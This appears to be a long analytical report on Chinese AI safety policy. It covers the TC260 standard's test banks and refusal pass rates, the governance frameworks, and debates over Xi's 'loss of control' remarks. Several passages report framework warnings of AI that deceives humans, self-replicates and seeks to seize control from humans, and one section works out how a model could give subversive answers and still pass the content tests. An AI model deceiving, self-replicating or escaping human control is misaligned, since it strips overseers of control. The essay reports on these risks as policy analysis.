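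Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the measures are general and that supporting documents contain the details of the tests. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first full set in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but officials use it when they register and evaluate services, so companies have good reason to follow it.

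According to its introduction, the national standard is mainly for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A government worried mainly about engineered viruses would have little reason to select services by their power to mobilise people. The standard also applies only to services for the public, so it does not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use, however capable.

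### Thirty-one risks and 2,000 questions

The national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks in five groups. The last column of the table shows the number of risks in each group multiplied by the minimum number of test questions a company must write for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism; promoting terrorism or pornography | 400 |
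| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright; disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy; harm to health | 140 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so companies choose how to distribute the rest. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and companies should update them every month.

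In the main test, people ask the model at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions and judge the answers. Software then checks the answers to another draw of at least 1,000 questions, either by looking for keywords or by sorting the text into categories. In each round, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A second test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set the same pass rates.

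The first risk on the list is "incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system". The standard contains no sample questions, but a company might write one such as "Write a leaflet calling on factory workers to bring down the Communist Party." For this risk, the company would need at least 50 questions for the main test, 20 for the refusal test, and 200 keywords for the software to look for.

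A model that writes the leaflet fails the question in both tests, and one that declines passes it in both. A model that instead writes an essay on why workers should support the Party probably passes the main test, because the essay incites nobody, but fails the refusal test because it answered.

A company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, because the questions that the model should answer must include at least 20 on China's system and 20 on its history. "How does China choose its president?" would be a question it should answer. A question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 is harder to classify, because it could count as history, as harm to the national image or as "false and harmful information". Companies write their own criteria for recognising each risk, and a cautious company would probably have its model refuse to answer.

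The pass rates give politics no extra weight. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank are about subversion, a draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give subversive answers to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were safe. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would be about subversion, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would score 96%, just above the pass mark. If it also answered every question on national security and separatism, it would fail with about 88%. The political priority is therefore clearer in the regulator's audits than in the published scores.

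CSET translated the standard's May 2024 draft, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and says the standard is mainly meant to prevent content that the Party finds objectionable. CSET includes bullying, pornography, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power in this category. In a note on the final version, it says it is unclear whether the stricter requirements can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

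### The clause on long-term risks

The 31 risks don't explicitly include an AI that escapes, copies itself or helps someone build a weapon. A company could put a question about making nerve gas under terrorism, or under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard doesn't require one. Testers would also miss a model that copies itself, because they judge only its answers to set questions.

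The February 2024 document did mention these dangers. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the use of AI to write malicious software or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies could meet the requirement without running or reporting any tests for these dangers.

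Less than three months later, the overview in the draft national standard contained no such passage, and the final version has none either. The committee was still concerned about the same dangers, since it warned of them in a framework it published in September 2024. It may have wanted to limit the standard to what companies could already test.

The final standard also omits a February 2024 requirement that companies assess whether their supplies of chips, software and computing power could be interrupted. Beijing was still worried about chips in 2025, so an omission from this standard is weak evidence about what the leaders fear.

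### What the Governance Framework warns of

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers a much wider range of harms than the standard. It divides them into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. The inherent risks include models that nobody can explain, invented facts and stolen data. The application risks include cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to "ideological security".

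Version 1.0 lists an AI takeover last among the application risks, under "ethical risks". The entry describes how AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". The item just before it covers changing views on employment, fertility and education, so the list evidently isn't in order of severity.

Version 1.0 lists weapons under "real-world risks" and warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It says developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training data and improve their ability to trace how people end up using their systems.

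The committee released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The preface attributes the update to advances "beyond expectation", including models that reason better and small, capable models that anyone can download. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the new passage on takeover, which says that sudden leaps in intelligence "cannot be excluded" and that an AI which became self-aware and sought power could end up "vying with humanity for control".

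Version 2.0 also proposes remedies in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which puts human control first, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". The paper quotes a commentary by Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who regards the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important changes. Hong says it brought "existential risks", such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, into policy considerations.

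Some of the remedies are weak. Version 2.0 warns that freely downloadable models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, it calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from downloadable models, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

The official English of the two versions also uses "loss of control" in different senses. In version 1.0, it describes a failure caused by misuse or an outside attack, in a passage on systems such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. In version 2.0, it describes terrorists obtaining knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Neither case involves a machine that turns against people, but the takeover passages show that the committee had that danger in mind too. Xi's "loss of control" could therefore refer to any of the three.

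### Does any of it bind?

Neither version of the framework is binding, so a company can ignore the advice on circuit breakers without breaking any rule. The Cyberspace Administration called version 2.0 a "technical document" when announcing it, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Parts of the framework could still become binding. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first version, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October some of those standards were in force, but the ones Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content.

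Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", in its summary *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

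### Xi's "inherent and secondary" risks

Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC confirms that the class was new in 2025, although Geopolitechs says the first version also had it. The expanded framework offers a way to interpret the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) in Xi's July 2026 keynote.

| Class | Examples from the two versions | Closest words in Xi's keynote |
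|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Unexplainable models, invented facts, poisoned training data, interrupted chip supplies | 内生, "inherent" |
| Application | Deepfakes, cyberattacks, weapons misuse, threats to "ideological security" | 滥用恶用, "abuses and malicious use" |
| Derivative | Job losses, strain on electricity and water, emotional dependence on chatbots, AI competing with humans for control | 衍生, "secondary" |

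If Xi's drafters borrowed these classes, an AI takeover would be one of his "secondary" risks, alongside unemployment and high electricity use, rather than a danger inherent in the technology.

The class of inherent risks would cover more than flaws in AI systems. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati suggests that Xi's distinction might show concern about safety flaws in model design. Most of the examples fit that reading, but version 1.0 also lists supply chains as an inherent risk and warns that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to disrupt them, so American chip controls would count as an inherent risk of AI.

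Threats to ideology fall mainly into the application class, which the phrase "inherent and secondary" omits. However, version 1.0 also treats harmful material in training data as an inherent risk.

Xi may have borrowed both words from the framework, but this is unproven. His drafters probably knew the framework, because the committee wrote it to carry out his 2023 initiative. But both words are common in Chinese, and Xi could have used them without the framework in mind.

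### New proposals and enforcement

In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It included a section on "respecting diverse governance models", so at least part of it was meant for other governments. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference that month, heard speakers discuss whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers so that officials could monitor them in real time.

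Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's keynote to lead to tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. Capability testing would be an important change because the existing tests check whether a model's answers are acceptable, not whether the model could, for instance, break into a power company's network.

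Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in the same forum that China still placed only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general models that companies build services on. Lu thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of these models as a distant concern while China was behind, and became more interested as Chinese models approached the frontier. Another possible motive is credibility as a global leader, which requires Beijing to address other countries' concerns.

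Some of the strictest reported controls on an AI company are meant to protect China's technology from foreigners. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. According to Singer and Sheehan, officials also advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. This suggests a fear of losing ground to the United States more than a fear of what the models might do.

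### Do binding rules reveal the real fear?

The rules seem to support the regime-security reading. Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, writing for CSIS, says the government's first priority is managing risk, particularly where undesirable content or national security could threaten "regime integrity". The warnings about an AI takeover appear in a document that companies don't have to follow.

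One reply is that regulators start with products people already use. They may test for a harm because it is common and easy to measure, even if the government fears other harms more. Regulators elsewhere also concentrate on how people use AI. Yao (2026) finds in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, that regulation around the world has moved from algorithms and foundation models towards particular uses.

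This is a good reply for loss of control, because a regulator can't easily set a pass mark for something that nobody can yet measure reliably. Sheehan and Singer note that methods for measuring AI safety are immature everywhere, and that China's system for evaluating the most serious risks is behind America's.

The reply is much less convincing for weapons. Companies could test a chatbot's answers about nerve gas the same way as its answers about subversion, by adding 50 questions to the bank. TC260 had named chemical and biological weapons as a danger in February 2024, so it hadn't overlooked them. It still wrote a standard that requires questions about defamation and none about weapons, which is some evidence that weapons had a lower priority for this regulator. But the regulator mainly handles online content, and another agency may have been working on weapons.

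The content tests are also doubtful evidence about the worst case. The 90% pass mark lets a model give a bad answer to one provocative question in ten, which would be strangely lenient if such answers could bring down the Party. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials might accept this because a chatbot talks to one user at a time, so a bad answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen doesn't threaten the Party's ideological control the way a viral post does. Officials seem to treat disloyal answers as a routine problem to keep at a manageable level.

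If China's rules show what its leaders fear, the softening of the 2023 measures deserves as much weight as the measures themselves. Regulators had a stricter text ready but relaxed it when China was behind in AI and its economy was weak. The leadership seems to have worried more then about falling further behind than about what chatbots might say.

A compulsory test for weapons knowledge or self-copying that could block a model's release would be better evidence of concern about a humanity-wide catastrophe than another speech. The grading standard that TC260 began work on in September 2025 could be a step toward such a test if regulators attach duties to its highest level.

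## Where does the language about humanity come from, and for whom is it meant?

Chinese scientists were writing about machines that escape human control several years before the internet regulator's committee listed the danger. A few of them advise the government, and one has lectured the Politburo, so they could have raised their fears with Xi in person, but their access to him doesn't show that they did.

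### Scientists with access

The table separates documented contacts from guesses. Many of the details come from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a history of China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

| Scientist or scholar | Contact on record | Warning | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen (also written Wen Gao), computer scientist | Lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018 | A 2021 paper on catastrophe from AGI, with six co-authors | That he raised catastrophe in the lecture |
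| Andrew Yao, computer scientist | Received a letter from Xi in 2024 | "We are going to be eliminated" if nobody acts, July 2024 | That the two have discussed AI's dangers |
| Xue Lan, policy scholar | Chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance; advises the cabinet | A 2023 paper on extreme risks, with Yao and others | That the cabinet shares his fears |
| Zeng Yi, computer scientist | Sits on a national committee on AI governance | Human extinction, at the UN Security Council in July 2023 | That leaders agree with him |

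Gao had the most direct access. His paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), came out three years after his lecture, but the work may have begun earlier. It credits funding from an advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering whose number begins with 2019, the year after the lecture. The academy advises the government, so some officials may well have read the argument, but whether it reached Xi is unknown.

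The paper traces the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. Gao is listed last of the seven authors, a position often given to a senior scientist, so it is hard to know how much of the text he wrote. Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* takes these scientists seriously but finds the paper rambling. The authors call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give an AGI human values, then write a paragraph later that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult. An official who read the paper would have learned that a catastrophe was possible, but not much about how to prevent one.

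Gao has since sounded calmer. According to Sheehan, he described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. A Party study guide for May 2025 from Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) recommends an article by Gao. In its title, Gao urges readers to seize AI's "historic opportunity", and the subtitle describes the article as an explanation of Xi's thinking on the subject. If Gao has influenced Xi, he may have made Xi more hopeful about AI as easily as more afraid of it.

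Xue Lan's influence is easier to trace, because Xi's phrase "always under human control" first appeared in the 2021 Ethical Norms, which Xue's committee wrote. In an October 2023 paper, Xue and Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign scientists in warning that unchecked AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". But the Norms were largely about the rights of users, so Xi could have adopted the phrase without sharing the fear of extinction.

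Xue also writes about AI as a source of growth. Xue and Jiang (2025), in *Generative AI-driven paradigm shift for future industrial innovation*, call the technology a "core engine" and list trustworthy governance last of three recommendations, after mastering key technologies and training people. The journal devoted that issue to industrial innovation, which explains some of the emphasis.

Yao speaks more bluntly than Xue. He told the 2024 Shanghai conference that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves. Xi sent him the letter that same year. Xinhua called it a reply in its headline, so Yao had evidently written first. Singer and colleagues describe the letter as praise for Yao's scientific work, which doesn't suggest that he and Xi were corresponding about extinction.

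Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first, near Oxford in October 2023, produced a letter calling for coordinated action against "unacceptable risks to humanity". The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a statement recommending red lines that AI developers should not cross. The head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the statement, and two months later his company agreed to international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. An alliance guided by China's industry ministry then issued a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

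So there is a plausible path from the scientists' meetings to Chinese companies, with a signed document at each stage. No comparable record connects the meetings to the Politburo. Sheehan notes that academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate. This makes it more likely in Beijing than in Washington that scientists' ideas would reach top leaders without a public record.

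### Doubters and lecturers

Leaders who asked for advice would have heard several opinions. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) described China's elite as split over AI. At the conference where Gao called AGI distant, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China, worries mostly about the systems that already exist. In a 2022 speech he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but regarded fraud with deepfakes as a serious problem already. He also said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as clever as humans. Instead, in Logogram's translation, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang was talking about neural networks that behave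 unpredictably. If Xi's drafters use "loss of control" as Zhang did, they may be describing a fault in today's products. (Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress such faults.)

A leader could cite Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the 2021 paper, to support either a pause in AI development or a race. Huang signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and he expects AGI around 2045. More recently he has said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and that nobody should blunt the spear.

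The two most recent lecturers on technology came from outside this debate. Zheng Nanning, who spoke to the Politburo in April 2025, works on computer vision and self-driving vehicles at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Yu Xiaohui, who lectured on future industries in January 2026, is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute concerned with telecommunications and digital industry. The leaders could have invited Yao instead, which suggests that they did not mainly want to hear about human extinction.

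Besides explaining the subject, Yu made proposals for the leadership's work, according to the readout in China Information News (2026). His academy belongs to China's AI safety association, and Singer and colleagues list it among the members that have done substantial work on testing AI models. Yu could therefore have known the arguments about runaway AI well. It is not known whether he influenced the words "loss of control over technology" in Xi's speech that day.

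### Kissinger's last visit

The language about humanity may also have reached Xi through Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, who visited Beijing in July 2023. The Economist reported that he warned Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI.

Official accounts support only part of this. On 19 July Kissinger met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and both Global Times and Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023) reported that they discussed AI. Kissinger met Xi the next day, with Wang present. The official readout, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), covers old friendship, the one-China principle and the state of relations, but not AI. Readouts leave out so much that this is only weak evidence that AI didn't come up, and Kissinger had no obvious reason to raise it with Wang and then drop it with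 Xi. He probably did give the warning, but Xi's answer is unknown.

Kissinger's public statements suggest what he would have said. In a television interview that May, he worried about how fast AI would act in a crisis and said he was trying to draw attention to it as he once had to nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2023). Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay from that autumn, also warns of machines that set their own objectives and small groups that use AI to produce deadly viruses. It calls for Joe Biden and Xi to meet privately and tell each other how they personally assess the risks. Kissinger had met Xi only months earlier, but the essay does not mention Xi's own assessment.

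The dates also limit how much Kissinger can have changed. He arrived seven weeks after the May 2023 security meeting and almost two years after the Ethical Norms. By 18 July, two days before he saw Xi, China's ambassador had already spoken to the UN Security Council about AI escaping human control. Kissinger may have made an existing worry more respectable among China's top leaders, since Xi received him as an old friend of China.

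Some Chinese strategists instead took Kissinger's comparison of AI with the bomb as a reason to compete. An essay in Chinese from Tsinghua CISS, a strategy centre at Tsinghua University, starts from his view that only nuclear weapons, cyber technology and AI are truly strategic. It accepts that AI is destructive, but argues that a great power must always stay in the first rank of technology and calls safety and governance the key to winning.

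Unofficial talks continued after Kissinger died in November 2023. The Economist described a series of quiet meetings between American technology executives, former officials and Chinese counterparts, known as the Kissinger Dialogues. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that by 2026 Concordia AI had counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. It also found that former negotiators expected much less from China than AI safety advocates did. In April 2026 three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that loss of control was a shared danger. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, they wrote that they came home believing there was a basis for structured talks. Their trip came after Xi's January speech, so it can't explain his wording.

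### An association built for foreign partners

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build, gives the scientists a more formal platform. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads the Tsinghua strategy centre, became its public champion and says it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry gave that support, and found no sign that the association has its own budget or staff.

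At its launch in Paris in February 2025, the association presented a document calling for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This is some of the plainest language about humanity from any body with Chinese government support. The Chinese version contains the same phrase (灾难性或生存性风险), so the translators did not add it for foreigners.

Other wording does differ between the English and Chinese versions. The English document refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese refers to their willingness to cooperate on AI *development* and safety governance. The association's name likewise puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese. Its website existed only in English when Singer and colleagues looked.

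Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, while many of the experts involved were sincerely worried. They also think that Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after the launch, suggest that the association may be influencing the leadership. The case for this influence is weaker than the case for official support. The timing fits, and Xi called for early warning, as the launch document had, but the 2021 Ethical Norms had also called for it, and Chinese emergency planners use the term for floods.

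### What officials have told foreigners

Zhang Jun, the ambassador who addressed the Security Council in July 2023, did more than mention a stop button. He called for rules to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and for countries to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", as quoted by MIRI. He also mentioned machines that kill autonomously, so part of his concern was weapons. Zeng Yi went further at the same briefing, warning that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. Zhang, who represented the government, did not use the word "extinction" in the passages MIRI quotes.

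That November, Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science, attended a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, where China and 28 other parties signed a declaration about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Because it includes unintentional harm, the warning covers more than terrorists or hackers. But the declaration was a joint text, and it placed no new requirements on the signatories. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and that signing kept China involved whether or not its leaders shared the fear of catastrophe.

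Xi's November 2024 agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons was harder to reach, taking a year of "grinding diplomacy" according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. It concerns only one decision in nuclear war, and little followed. When Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth.

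Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, took up the theme at Davos in January 2025. He said that if the world allowed "reckless competition among countries" to continue, it would meet a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said AI could be Ali Baba's treasure cave rather than Pandora's box if it had rules made under the United Nations. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also used the image of Pandora's box that March.

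The danger Ding describes comes from rivalry between states, and his remedy is a rule-making process in which China has a strong position. Even a listener with no opinion about runaway machines could understand the speech as criticism of American policy. But racing could make an AI disaster more likely by pushing companies to release models before testing them properly, so Ding's complaint about rivalry could also be a warning about safety.

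In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that countries should form a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". By the summer of 2026 Li and then Xi had spoken more directly about the danger, both referring to loss of control. Chinese experts went further. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* describes a discussion on Capitol Hill that Xue and Zeng joined at the end of April 2026. Zeng said there was no practical way yet to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented.

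Some Americans who had dealt with Beijing were sceptical of such official talks. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, called their scepticism appropriate but still wanted AI on the agenda, because a model built in either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

### Is it only diplomacy?

A sceptic can explain all these statements without assuming that Chinese leaders fear for humanity. Talk of shared danger makes China look responsible to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and it gives China a part in writing the rules.

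The second half of this explanation is stronger. Britain made the dangers of the most advanced models the main subject at Bletchley, so a government that wanted a place there had to be willing to discuss those dangers. Poorer countries have less use for such talk. A health minister who needs computers and trained staff gains little from a promise about stop buttons, and Xi's offers of training places and weather warnings are much more likely to win that minister over.

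If leaders use this language only for foreigners, it should be missing from what they tell their own officials. Xi's two speeches from July 2026 seem to fit that pattern. He spoke of loss of control to the foreign delegates in Shanghai but not to Chinese scientists nine days earlier. Both speeches are available in full, so editors can't have caused the difference.

Xi's January 2026 speech to the Politburo suggests that the language was not meant for foreigners. He named "loss of control over technology" in a closed meeting. The editors then left the phrase out of the readout, which foreign analysts read at once, and published it only later, in Qiushi. If the phrase had been meant for foreign readers, they would have
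 put it in the readout.

The order of events also counts against the sceptic. Officials could read the phrase in Qiushi before foreign audiences heard it from Li or Xi. The words about human control had likewise appeared in a domestic document before they were used at a forum for foreign leaders.

Chinese scientists have also been saying such things at home for years. Most of the statements that Logogram collects are in Chinese, many come from events with entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. According to the essay, some experts may speak up partly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, but a plot to fool foreigners is very unlikely. *Ethical risks of frontier science and technology* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was also written in Chinese for domestic readers, and appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It says in one sentence that the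 risks of new technologies bear on individual rights, social stability, national security and the lasting development of humanity.

### Is one phrase enough?

The scientists' writings show that the subject is open for discussion in China, but only the leaders' own words can show what they say in private. The January speech is nearly the only evidence of that, and the phrase in it is only four characters long and may not have been about AI. Editors can also revise a speech before Qiushi prints it, so the wording may date from the spring rather than January. Even if editors did add the phrase later, they added it to a text meant mainly for officials.

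In the full text, Xi (2026) moves directly from the risks to asking for deeper international cooperation, active participation in global governance, and standards and rules that countries draw up together. This suggests a milder version of the sceptic's claim. Xi evidently sees control and rule-making as parts of one job. China does want a say in the rules, and he tells his own colleagues so, but that is no reason to think the worry about control is fake. A government that expects a technology to be dangerous has more reason to want to help write its rules.

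Xi also had a domestic reason to worry. In the same speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), he placed China's future industries among the world's leaders overall. A country in that position could have the first serious accident itself. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders may see homegrown AI as more likely to cause trouble than foreign products that most citizens can't use.

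The strict form of the sceptic's claim, that Chinese leaders speak only to foreigners about losing control, is therefore probably false. One counterexample refutes it, provided the published text is faithful to the speech. The readouts of the two Politburo sessions on AI may have left out similar words.

When Chinese leaders warn of a danger to humanity, they mostly do so abroad. Xi told the Politburo that technology might go out of control, but didn't say that this might harm humanity. Words such as "catastrophic" and "existential" appear in a declaration negotiated at a British summit and in a document that a Chinese association took to Paris, but not in the published record of what Xi has told the Politburo about AI.

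## Why do analysts draw opposite conclusions from the same passages?

Foreign analysts of Xi's remarks on AI mostly work from the same texts and seldom dispute the translation, yet they disagree about what he fears. DigiChina invited specialists to comment on two of these texts, the readout of the April 2025 Politburo session and the July 2026 Shanghai keynote, soon after each appeared, so the disagreement over them is easy to follow.

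### Singer and Toner on the April 2025 readout

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the words "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He took the session as a sign that China's leaders saw a need to address substantial risks "from powerful AI models". He also thought China's AI safety movement, though still a minority, was gaining influence.

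Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since the 2018 session. AI had advanced enormously, yet the readout didn't mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents, let alone AGI. She inferred that these developments did not especially interest the Politburo.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Singer compared what Xi said about risk with what he had said about it before, while Toner compared the readout with what had happened in AI. Xi could have grown more worried about AI without giving much thought to superintelligence. The views do conflict over Singer's words "from powerful AI models", because the readout doesn't single out any kind of model.

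Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI take a position between them. They accept much of Singer's evidence, including that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented and that safety got a whole paragraph when such documents normally give it a sentence or two. But they point out that Xi named no technologies and gave no concrete scenarios, and they trace much of the paragraph to older texts, including the 2021 Ethical Norms and the national emergency plan. In their view, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's existing policy.

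Singer also expected "imminent regulatory action", while Wagner and Zhou doubted that the speech would speed up regulation much, because the standards agencies already had detailed work plans. An emergency guide and an amended Cybersecurity Law followed within about six months, but the guide was advice for companies and the amendment gave developers no new duties. In August 2026, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A broad AI law was still some way off sixteen months after the session, so Wagner and Zhou's forecast has been more accurate.

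Singer and Kristy Loke also disagree in the forum about what Xi meant by calling AI a "global public good". Singer traced the term to a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the scientists' meetings that Andrew Yao helps convene, and said this showed that ideas from the international safety debate could enter Chinese policy. Loke read the phrase as a promise to help poorer countries build up their AI. Xi's later usage favours Loke's reading. In the keynote, he says that China provides "international public goods relating to AI", and his examples are mostly about training, capacity and cooperation.

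Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute picked out "paradigm shift", a term that foreign AI researchers use for leaps in capability. She concluded that Beijing was more likely to promote AGI and look for ways to govern it than to suppress it for fear of losing control. But she also found that a People's Daily article had used the phrase for upgrading traditional industries. People may borrow a phrase without keeping its original meaning, so their use of it is weak evidence that they share the hopes or fears of those they borrowed it from.

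### Four readings of the Shanghai keynote

Rebecca Arcesati, Xiaomeng Lu and Kendra Schaefer commented on the keynote in DigiChina's second forum. MIRI quoted the keynote in a memo the same month. The four relied on different parts of it.

| Reader | Part of the speech | Conclusion | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcesati, Mercator Institute for China Studies | "Loss of control"; "inherent and secondary risks" | Leaders may worry more that AI will behave unpredictably | Whether they share the concern about alignment |
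| Lu, Eurasia Group | The prominence of the risk passage; early warning | A "subtle but meaningful posture shift" on safety | Whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic" |
| Schaefer, Trivium China | Open source; laws, monitoring and emergency response | Regulation will tighten, but open releases will continue for now | Whether China's new AI organisation will attract enough countries |
| MIRI | "Loss of control"; "always under human control" | Xi warned that AI could escape human control | None |

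Lu's argument rests partly on where Xi discusses risk in his two July speeches. She says that leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or give it a "dutiful nod", and that both speeches depart from this. In the keynote, risk is the second of four points, but the keynote opened a meeting on AI governance, where a speaker could hardly leave risk until the end. In the speech to scientists nine days earlier, risk was the last of six points, where Lu says leaders used to put it. Her claim that Xi gave the subject more substance than before is stronger.

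Schaefer focuses on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She notes that releasing them becomes riskier as they grow more powerful, and that Xi encouraged it anyway. In her view, the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Xi's encouragement is hard to reconcile with the view that he mainly fears a runaway model, since nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copies.

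Chinese developers' release of open models doesn't settle the question, because openness has some safety benefits. According to the Reuters report, Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect open models and adapt them for defence. Arcesati also mentions press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. She couldn't tell whether the motive was concern about alignment or a wish to keep know-how from leaking abroad, so even if Beijing had imposed a ban, analysts would have disagreed about why.

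### What MIRI's ellipsis removes

The memo says that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", then quotes him on AI's "staggering speed" and on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", with an ellipsis between the two.

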